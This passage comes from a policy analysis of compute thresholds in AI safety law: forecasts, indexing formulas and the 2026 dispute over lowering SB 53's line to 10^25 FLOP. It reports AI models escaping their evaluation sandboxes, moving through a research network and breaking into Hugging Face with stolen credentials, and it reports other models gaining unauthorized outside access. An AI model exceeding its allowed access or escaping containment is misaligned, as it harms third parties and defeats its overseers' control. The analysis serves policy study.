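The usual remedy for over-capture is to raise the threshold, but that requires a forecast. Suppose a regulator wants to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run and is setting a threshold for two years from now. It expects the largest run to grow 4.5 times a year from 10^27 operations today, reaching 10^27 × 4.5^2, or about 2 × 10^28, so it sets the threshold at 2 × 10^27. If spending stalls instead, the largest run after two years uses 1.96 × 10^27 operations, and no model exceeds the threshold.

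Models would meanwhile have continued to improve. If efficiency tripled each year, the largest run would have about 18 times the effective compute of today's largest, yet its developer would have no duties under the threshold. If efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the run would still have more than four times as much effective compute as today's largest.

The error grows with the length of the forecast, as the next table shows. In each row, the regulator sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run expected if the trend continues, and the counts use the rule of 15 models per order of magnitude.

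| Forecast made for | Threshold | New models a year above it in a slowdown | On trend | In an overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead | 2.1 × 10^26 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| One year ahead | 4.5 × 10^26 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Two years ahead | 2.0 × 10^27 | 0 | 15 | 22 |

After two years, a threshold covers about 50% more models than the regulator planned for if spending overshoots, and none if it slows down. This asymmetry favours raising a threshold in small steps. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing it every six months and planning each time for training compute to roughly double. On these figures, that schedule would still cover most of the intended models in a slowdown.

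Published forecasts are similarly sensitive to growth rates at high thresholds. In an appendix to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning vary the growth in total AI computing from about 3.7 times a year to about 4.9. With the faster growth, the median number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2027 rises from 106 to 136, while the number above 10^27 more than quadruples, from 4 to 17. Neither growth rate is close to the slowdown case. Epoch AI expects the first model at 10^28 in 2027 in its aggressive scenario, 2028 in its median scenario and 2029 in its conservative scenario.

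An overly high threshold does less damage if officials can lower it quickly. The FRONTIER Act as introduced let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could have corrected an increase made just before a slowdown. A threshold indexed to the largest training run observed would avoid this error because it needs no forecast.

### When computing moves from training to use

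Training compute can also stay flat while total spending on AI grows. A developer may decide that it will gain more by spending its next billion dollars on running an existing model for longer on each question than on training a larger one. The laws do not count compute used to run a model, so this spending does not change the developer's total for the threshold.

Erben and colleagues describe several ways to turn computing during use into better performance. A model can reason through intermediate steps before it answers, generate many answers and keep the best, or search through possible sequences of steps. Generating many answers is the easiest to put into numbers. If a model solves a problem in a proportion p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

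1 − (1 − p)^N

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 100. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can tell which answer is right. That is easy for code that either breaks into a system or doesn't, and much harder for a recipe that someone has to test in a laboratory.

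The extra computing is tiny compared with training. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. A hundred attempts of that length take 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of California's threshold. One user can therefore afford to get much more out of a model on one difficult problem. Using this much computing for millions of customers is expensive, so it competes with training for a developer's budget.

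The worked example can include this shift as a fourth case, in which training compute does not grow. With efficiency tripling each year, the developer at 2 × 10^25 operations matches today's 10^26 models after 1.5 years and never crosses the threshold. At the other efficiency rates, the developer takes four years or one year to match them and still never crosses it. If longer reasoning adds as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the developer matches them immediately. Ho and Berg's estimate for the first reasoning models was about twice that on some science and mathematics tests, so a fivefold gain is a reasonable assumption for those tasks, though it may be too high for others.

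A complete halt in the growth of training compute would be an extreme outcome for a company whose total compute is growing quickly. If the total grows fourfold in a year, the largest run stays the same size only if its share falls by three-quarters, for example from 20 percent to 5 percent. A company might do this once, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but if it made the same cut every year, it would soon almost stop training large models.

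A partial shift has a smaller effect on the number of models covered. When Kumar and Manning replace their usual training share of 30 to 40 percent with a forecast of 70 to 90 percent, the share more than doubles, but their median count of models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 rises only about 30 percent, from 81 to 105. Their paper prints the same figures for a different test, evidently by mistake, since the unusually high count for 2024 fits only the larger training share. The main problem with a shift towards use is that models below the threshold become more capable than one would expect from their training compute.

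Erben and colleagues (2025) treat the compute used to run a model as outside the purpose of a threshold for developers, because customers and other companies decide how much of it to use. They accept that a combined measure might be useful in some contexts. Some of this compute does count toward the legal total when a developer uses long reasoning or repeated attempts to train the model itself. Erben and colleagues also warn that the threshold would stop working as an early warning if developers kept the same base models and improved them with further training that takes little compute. At the time, they saw no sign of this in the trend of training compute.

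### Signs from late 2026

Hardware price-performance improves 1.49 times a year, so the trend growth rate requires spending on the largest training runs to triple annually. The overshoot requires spending to grow 5.4-fold a year, while in the slowdown it is flat or falls slightly. Nobody publishes figures for this spending, so the evidence has to come from companies' investment, their computing capacity and the markets that finance them.

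Investment was still rising quickly in the autumn. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole of 2026. All the guidance Fitzgerald quotes for 2027 is for higher spending, and he thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four companies. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60 percent (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). It had previously expected 50 percent growth for 2027.

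These forecasts imply that computing will grow more slowly than the trend in training runs. A 60 percent rise in spending, multiplied by the gain in price-performance, would buy 2.4 times as much computing in 2027 as in 2026. Fitzgerald's $1 trillion implies about twice as much. If the largest runs grew at those rates and efficiency tripled, the developer in the example would have an unregulated interval of 1.0 to 1.4 years. That is two to three times as long as on trend but much shorter than in the slowdown.

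The largest AI developers have been growing faster than the companies that supply them. According to Epoch AI in May 2026, OpenAI's president testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, triple the figure for 2025. Allowing for hardware gains, that would buy about 4.5 times as much computing, which matches the trend case if the share spent on the largest run stays the same. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implied slightly slower growth. Its data-centre capacity would rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the low double digits, growing about 2.5 times a year before any improvement in the chips.

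Epoch AI calculates that once these companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's supply, growing fourfold a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually. It considers such increases, from a starting point of around $1 trillion, feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A slowdown is therefore more likely later in the decade than in 2027.

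Investors became nervous about the spending in the autumn. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the Nasdaq 100's $1 trillion loss to fears about five technology companies' plans to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13 percent in a day (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). On 5 November an index of American semiconductor shares fell 12.2 percent, according to *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article on the retreat from AI hardware. The article also cites a JPMorgan private bank report that third-quarter investment by three large cloud companies fell short of market expectations. Analysts still raised their forecasts for the next twelve months, but by the smallest amount since late 2023.

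A fall in share prices can reduce training compute indirectly if companies need outside money, and by the autumn more of them did. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, at $62 billion over the previous year, down 70 percent. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow or cut other costs, but they can no longer pay for every increase out of current earnings. However, Google alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases, and such commitments mean that even a sharp change of plan would take time to affect the clusters on which developers train.

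Smaller cloud companies and data-centre developers are more exposed to a spending slowdown. In early December, 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, said that the research group Bloomberg Intelligence had cut its forecast of these companies' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40 percent, to $754.8 billion. That removes roughly $125 billion a year, equal to about 8 percent of what TrendForce expects nine much larger companies to spend in 2027. The cut is serious for the smaller companies but not large enough to stop growth in the industry as a whole.

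The reasons given for the cut were higher capital costs, difficulty in getting permits and construction delays, caused partly by electricity supply. Microsoft also lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, though its finance chief told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) also reports reduced forecasts at a time when chip-rental companies have customers lined up for years. Such delays postpone spending that a loss of demand would cancel, but either could hold back the largest training runs for a year or more.

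Electricity also makes a long overshoot unlikely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI training would need about 700 gigawatts by 2030 in its aggressive scenario and about 50 in its median scenario. Most projections put the world's total power supply for AI in 2030 at around 100 gigawatts. A single developer could still increase its training compute eightfold in one year by moving computing power from other work to one large run.

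The evidence suggests that growth in 2027 will fall between the slowdown and the trend, probably closer to the trend at the best-funded developers. None of this evidence separates the compute used to train models from the compute used to run them. Meta told investors that running its Muse AI was "very compute-intensive", and its capital budget combines spending on that with spending on training. Growth in training compute, the only kind the thresholds count, could therefore slow even while investment reaches record levels. A regulator could detect this only by requiring developers to report the compute used in their largest training runs.

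## The 2026 dispute over lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP

In 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained some of the year's most capable models with less than 10^26 operations, and asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. The investor David Sacks replied that the lower threshold would burden the wrong companies. The dispute followed a hacking incident that California's law did not cover, probably for reasons other than the compute threshold.

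### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model that was more capable, and switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials.

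The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and shut down the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after a configuration mistake let them reach the internet.

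SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). "Threshold" here most likely refers to harm. The Assembly's paper describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and published accounts of the hack mention none of these. KQED gives the same explanation and adds that the law excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

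Three of the four parts of the statute's definition require actual harm. These cover death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the harm exceeds amounts fixed in the law.

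The remaining part requires no injury and came closest to covering the hack. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an escape from the test, so it is doubtful that the exclusion applies. The state could still have concluded that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that the hack did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

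The hack was not reportable because nobody was hurt and the damage was too small. OpenAI was not exempt because of its size, since the duty to report applies to "any frontier model developer", in the words of a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, and OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million anyway. The law covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Assembly's paper does not give the training compute of either model it describes. But even if both were below 10^26, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the hack reportable.

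California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold but a broader definition of a reportable incident. It would have required reports of incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. That description fits the hack much better. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills and was running for Congress, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

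### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. Constantin does not mention any request to change the compute threshold.

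OpenAI's definition would close the gap that let the hack go unreported, because it depends on what a model does and requires no death, injury or billion-dollar loss. It would not cover incidents involving models too small to count as frontier models. The table applies each change to a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, assuming OpenAI's amendment leaves the 10^26 threshold in place.

| Version of the law | Model trained with 3 × 10^26 | Model trained with 5 × 10^25 |
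|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Threshold lowered to 10^25 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| OpenAI's amendment | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Both changes | Reportable | Reportable |

OpenAI had a commercial reason to propose this. It had already disclosed its own failure, and a legal requirement would put its competitors, who had no duty to disclose theirs, under the same scrutiny. The definition is also narrow. The day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape would probably not count unless the model had also threatened another company's confidential information.

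### California's November report

Governor Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents working to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The order led to the state's 18 November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report's recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

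None of the recommendations in that summary changes the 10^26 threshold, but the summary covers only the main proposals, so the omission is weak evidence that the state wants to keep the number. If baseline standards applied to every AI company, the threshold would matter less, because companies below it would also have duties. The Legislature might still use it to determine which companies have heavier duties.

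The proposal to expand incident reporting deals more directly with what went wrong in July. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, also concludes that the government needs fuller information about serious incidents. It treats which companies to cover as a separate decision that California still has to make.

Newsom had political reasons to present the report as a major step. He had vetoed the broader bill, and when he released the recommendations in Washington, he attacked President Trump for leaving AI companies to police themselves. Newsom will not enact the recommendations himself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's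 first yearly recommendations on the law's definitions are due around the same time.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier. Some had used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI took over more algorithmic research, even if training runs did not grow much.

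A rough comparison supports the point about algorithms. If Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to surpass Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26, mid-2025) before December 2026, the compute needed for that level of capability fell at least fivefold in about 17 months, or at least threefold a year. That matches the usual estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains, though some of the drop may only reflect wasted compute in Grok 4's training.

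McCandlish gave no model names or totals. "Most" could describe a year in which Anthropic released many small models and a few very large ones, and a model can advance the frontier in one area, such as coding, without being the company's best overall. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5.

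It is only partly clear what the figure includes. According to backslashN, McCandlish later confirmed that it covers post-training and reinforcement learning, so a low total can't be explained by leaving those stages out entirely. But reinforcement learning can be counted in different ways. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training, 10^25 on updating the model during reinforcement learning, and 4 × 10^25 on generating the practice attempts. The total is 7 × 10^25 without the practice attempts and 1.1 × 10^26 with them. The European Commission would use the higher figure. Similar questions arise over the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train a larger parent model.

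On the same day, Kaplan (2026), another co-founder, published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing how well Anthropic's models predict text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a similar curve in November and suggested that developers use such measurements to set common limits on their progress. Readers cannot work out the missing compute totals from the curve, because better methods and more compute both reduce prediction error.

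If McCandlish's statement is accurate, it shows a gap in SB 53. Anthropic remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, and its size puts it in the tier with heavier duties. But the duty to publish a report on release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could legally have released most of its 2026 models without one. It also would not have to report a critical safety incident involving one of those models, even if someone died.

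The statement also gives some reason to doubt the median forecasts of 24 to 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. A leading developer that trains most of its models below the threshold adds fewer models to the total than those forecasts suggest, though other companies may have trained more large models than expected.

### Anthropic's case for 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. According to Sacks, the federal bill Anthropic drafted in the autumn uses the same number.

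McCandlish argues that 10^26 on its own will miss some highly capable models, which follows directly from Anthropic's account of its own training. In IT之家's summary, McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But SB 53's definition of harm would have excluded the hack at either threshold, so this example weakens the case for 10^25.

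McCandlish says that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. The proposal therefore seems to go against the company's own interest, though the cost to Anthropic is probably modest. It already has to maintain a safety framework for its largest models, and extending that framework to smaller ones is cheaper than building one from nothing, as a large competitor with no model above 10^26 would have to do.

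The claim of superior efficiency also appeals to investors. In October, 24/7 Wall St. reported that prediction-market traders put the chance of an Anthropic stock-market listing before the end of the year at 70 percent. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the information was a competitive disadvantage, although a statement without names or totals gives competitors little they can use.

### Sacks's objection

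Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, first objected to the 10^25 threshold in October. He wrote that some of the ideas in Anthropic's bill could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would struggle with costs that well-funded companies could easily absorb.

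Exempting developers with low revenue would address most of Sacks's complaint about small firms. California dealt with a similar objection this way. While SB 53 was before the Legislature, a State Assembly committee added a revenue condition of $100 million to the definition of a large developer "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and legislators later raised it to $500 million. If a 10^25 threshold applied only to developers above that revenue, a start-up with $20 million in sales and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have no duties.

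Whether lowering the line to 10^25 would affect start-ups depends on how the bill is written. McCandlish describes a threshold for large developers, while Sacks is criticizing a legislative draft. If that draft followed SB 53 and gave lighter duties to every developer above the compute threshold, the lower number would extend those duties to start-ups. Sacks's remark about true frontier companies suggests that he might accept some of the bill if its limit on who is covered were strict enough.

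Even a strict revenue condition would misclassify some developers. A software company with $2 billion in sales would be covered if it trained a customer-service model with 2 × 10^25 operations, even if that model was far behind the frontier. A laboratory with billions in funding but no sales would be exempt even if it used 9 × 10^25 operations to train one of the world's most capable models.

Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley does not describe the present. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, only two had passed 10^26 by mid-2025. Lowering the threshold would have added about ten companies, including several of the industry's largest.

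The word "eventually" makes the prediction more plausible. If hardware price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, the cost of 10^25 operations will fall from Clark's figure of $10.4 million in 2024 to about $3.5 million by the end of 2026 and $700,000 by the end of 2030. Thousands of companies could afford that, so a fixed threshold of 10^25 would gradually stop exempting small firms, and only the revenue condition would still exempt them.

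Sacks also has interests in the outcome. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups, the kind of company he says would bear the costs, and he served in an administration whose president had revoked the federal reporting rule based on 10^26.

### Whether leading models use 10^27 operations

Sacks's figure is plausible for the largest training runs. If the compute used in the largest run grew 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4's total, it would have reached 10^27 FLOP by around the end of 2025.

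This does not contradict McCandlish, who was talking about most of one company's models. Some developers may have trained models with 10^27 operations or more while Anthropic reached similar capabilities with a tenth as much compute. Anthropic may also have used 10^27 operations on its best models. The two statements conflict only if "leading" means the same thing in both. If one of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used 9 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is one-ninth of that, and Sacks's factor of 100 applies only to the models with the most compute.

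The difference matters for Sacks's aim of regulating only true frontier companies. The existing threshold of 10^26 operations would cover every leading model if they all used about 10^27, but it would miss any that used less than 10^26. A developer that trained all its models below 10^26 could be among the best in the world and have no duties under SB 53.

McCandlish's statement therefore supports a threshold below 10^26, but not 10^25 specifically. If the most efficient leading models used about 5 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cover them. By the earlier estimate of 15 new models a year for each order of magnitude, and before any revenue condition, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would add about eight models a year and a threshold of 10^25 about 15. Anthropic's phrase "considerably less" is too vague to justify one of these thresholds over the other.

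## Indexing the number to costs or to the largest models

An indexed threshold moves by a formula written into the law, so nobody has to choose each new number. The formula could follow a calendar, the largest training run, a ranking of models, the price of computing or measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. To compare these options, suppose again that the threshold is 10^26 operations today and the largest run uses 10^27. The compute used by the largest run then grows by a factor of 1.4 a year in a slowdown, 4.5 on trend and 8 in an overshoot.

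### Scheduled increases

The simplest formula raises the threshold by a fixed factor r every year:

T(t) = T0 × r^t

A fixed schedule needs no data once the law is in force, and any developer can work out the threshold for any future date. Its weakness is that r, the factor by which the threshold rises each year, is a forecast. If growth in training compute slows, no new models exceed the threshold after just under two years with r = 4.5, or after six and a half years with r = 2. If growth stays on trend, however, the threshold with r = 2 falls from a tenth of the largest run to a fiftieth within two years.

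Even within the usual estimate of four- to fivefold annual growth, the threshold after three years ranges from 6.4 × 10^27 (r = 4) to 1.25 × 10^28 (r = 5). A legislature that wants a schedule should therefore fix only one or two increases in advance.

### A fraction of the largest training run

A threshold can instead follow the largest run that developers have actually completed:

T(t) = f × M(t)

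Here M(t) is the training compute of the largest known model to date, and f is a fraction such as a tenth. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold and describe how a regulator could run one. At the start of each quarter, the regulator notes the largest model so far, and for the next three months the duties apply to every new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. By the end of the quarter, the threshold has fallen from a tenth of the largest run's compute to about a fifteenth if growth is on trend, or about a seventeenth in an overshoot.

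Their forecast of the number of new models above such a threshold each year is as follows, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold as a share of the largest run | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| A tenth | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| About a thirtieth | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

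The medians hardly change, whereas the median number of new models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 doubles from 17 in 2026 to 34 in 2028. Stable counts would suit an office with a fixed number of evaluators, but the stability comes largely from the method's assumption that training compute is divided among models in much the same way every year. If the proportions stay constant, so does the number of models near the top, however fast total compute grows.

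The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest has varied from year to year. Kumar and Manning counted 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, their method gave a median of 31, with the largest model set at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than Gemini Ultra had used the year before. More developers catch up with the largest run when it stops growing while total computing continues to rise, so a regulator who hires for 15 models a year should have a plan for 30.

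### The top N models or developers

A regulator who knows how many models it can examine could put that number in the rule:

T(t) = C_N(t)

C_N(t) is the training compute of the N-th largest model released during a set period, such as the previous year. With 15 new models per order of magnitude of training compute, the tenth-largest model uses about a fifth as much compute as the largest, and the twentieth-largest uses about a twentieth.

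These distances depend on how many companies are competing. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only about three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. If the spacing were the same further down, the tenth model would have less than a two-thousandth of the largest model's training compute. With a largest run of 10^27 operations, the rule would cover models down to about 5 × 10^23, well below the EU threshold. In the aggressive scenario, 56 models come within a factor of ten of the largest. The top ten would all be within a factor of 1.5, and the rule would impose no duties on dozens of others with nearly as much compute.

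A ranking also needs more precise data than developers can supply. At 15 models per order of magnitude, neighbouring models differ by about 17 percent on average, while the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. Officials could not reliably tell which model ranked tenth and which eleventh. A developer also could not know before training whether its model would qualify, because that depends on what competitors release. A company could push rivals out of the top ten by releasing several variants of one model, though ranking developers by their largest model would prevent this.

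A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 may select developers by rank. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but he did not identify them. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the bill as covering "large frontier AI developers", close to the term that SB 53 defines by training compute and revenue. Five may be Becker's estimate of how many companies meet such a definition, so his remark is weak evidence that the bill ranks developers.

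If a law selected the fastest-moving developers, it would have to define speed. A start-up whose largest run goes from 10^24 to 10^25 operations has grown tenfold. A leading company that goes from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 has only tripled, but it has added more than 200 times as much computing as the start-up. The bill's caps don't need an index, because a limit set as a share of a company's computing grows as the company's computing does. The state's emergency services office would still review the caps every quarter.

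### A dollar cost

A dollar rule covers models that cost more than a set amount to train. To convert the amount into operations, let B be the budget in dollars, v the number of useful operations a chip performs each second and p the price of a chip-hour:

T(t) = B × 3,600 × v / p

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take 69.4 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. At that rate, every model above 10^26 operations also meets the cost condition, so the compute threshold alone determines which models the bill would have covered.

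If chips become twice as fast at the same price, 10^26 operations cost $69 million and $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations. The dollar condition then becomes the stricter one. The bill would have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the slower chips but not on the faster ones.

Doubling the speed would not have required a new chip, since an Nvidia H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer planning a run slightly above 10^26 operations could therefore have avoided the bill's requirements by switching to 8-bit numbers.

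The dollar condition had little effect on the debate in 2024. ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* reported that no existing model had cost $100 million as of July, and Wiener said the bill was about models that did not exist yet. The condition would have mattered more each year, because computing would have become cheaper while the yearly inflation adjustments that the California Legislature provided for from 2026 preserved the budget's purchasing power. If price-performance improved by a factor of 1.49 a year from the slower starting speed, $100 million would buy more than 10^26 operations after ten months and 5.3 × 10^26 after five years.

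The state agency due to take over the compute threshold in 2027 could not have removed the $100 million condition. In the fifth year of this example, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more models. Requiring a dollar condition alongside a compute threshold spares small firms, but it also prevents officials from extending the law to models trained with less compute as algorithms improve.

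Market prices are easier to observe than secret training totals, but they do not always fall. If the rental price rose by 30 percent to $2.60, as chip prices did in 2026, $100 million would buy 1.1 × 10^26 operations at the faster speed instead of 1.44 × 10^26. SB 1047 used average cloud prices at the start of training, which protected developers against later changes and treated companies that owned their chips like those that rented them. But developers estimated those prices themselves. At the faster speed, a developer that assumed $1.80 an hour would have faced a threshold of 1.6 × 10^26 operations, compared with 1.3 × 10^26 at $2.20.

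### The largest published model

The US government adopted an automatic adjustment in January 2025, in an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models abroad, starting at 10^26 operations. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. The threshold was therefore

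T(t) = max(10^26, O(t))

where O(t) is the training compute of that published model. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 still applied. If a company had later published a leading model trained with 3 × 10^26, the threshold would have risen to that number for everyone.

The rule adjusted a second number in the same way. A model built from an open one came under the controls only if its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the most advanced open model's total, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when that model's total is 10^26 operations, so this threshold would have begun to rise at the same point as the first.

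This adjustment makes sense for export controls, because blocking the export of a model achieves little if foreigners can download a comparable one. A safety law has no such reason to exempt a closed model, which can do just as much harm after a similar one becomes public. The formula also measures the open model by the number of operations used to train it, so if its developer had wasted computing, publishing it would have lifted controls on more capable closed models trained with fewer operations.

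*The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, argues that the rule's exemptions made it largely symbolic. The adjustment was never tested in practice. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

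### A threshold that falls as algorithms improve

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training may make legal definitions in FLOP unsustainable. An index can respond by lowering the threshold in line with measured gains instead of an assumed yearly rate:

T(t) = T0 / A(t)

A(t) is the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency since the law took effect. To measure it, a regulator could choose a fixed set of tests and a reference model trained with 10^26 operations. The threshold would then equal the least training compute that any known model had used to match the reference model's scores. If a developer matched them with 4 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10^25.

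The measurement always comes late, because a developer that finds a more efficient method trains its first model with that method before the threshold falls. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the threshold at, say, half the measured minimum. It would still have to test models whose developers are not required to give it information, and developers could distort the index by tuning their models for the chosen tests.

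### The rules in a slowdown and an overshoot

After two years, the largest run reaches 2.0 × 10^27 operations in the slowdown, 2.0 × 10^28 on trend and 6.4 × 10^28 in the overshoot. The table gives each rule's threshold at that point, followed by the number of new models above it each year, assuming 15 models per order of magnitude. The other assumptions are that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49, and that the largest open model starts at 4 × 10^25 operations and grows as fast as the largest run.

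| Rule | Slowdown | Trend | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 10^26; 19 models | 10^26; 35 models | 10^26; 42 models |
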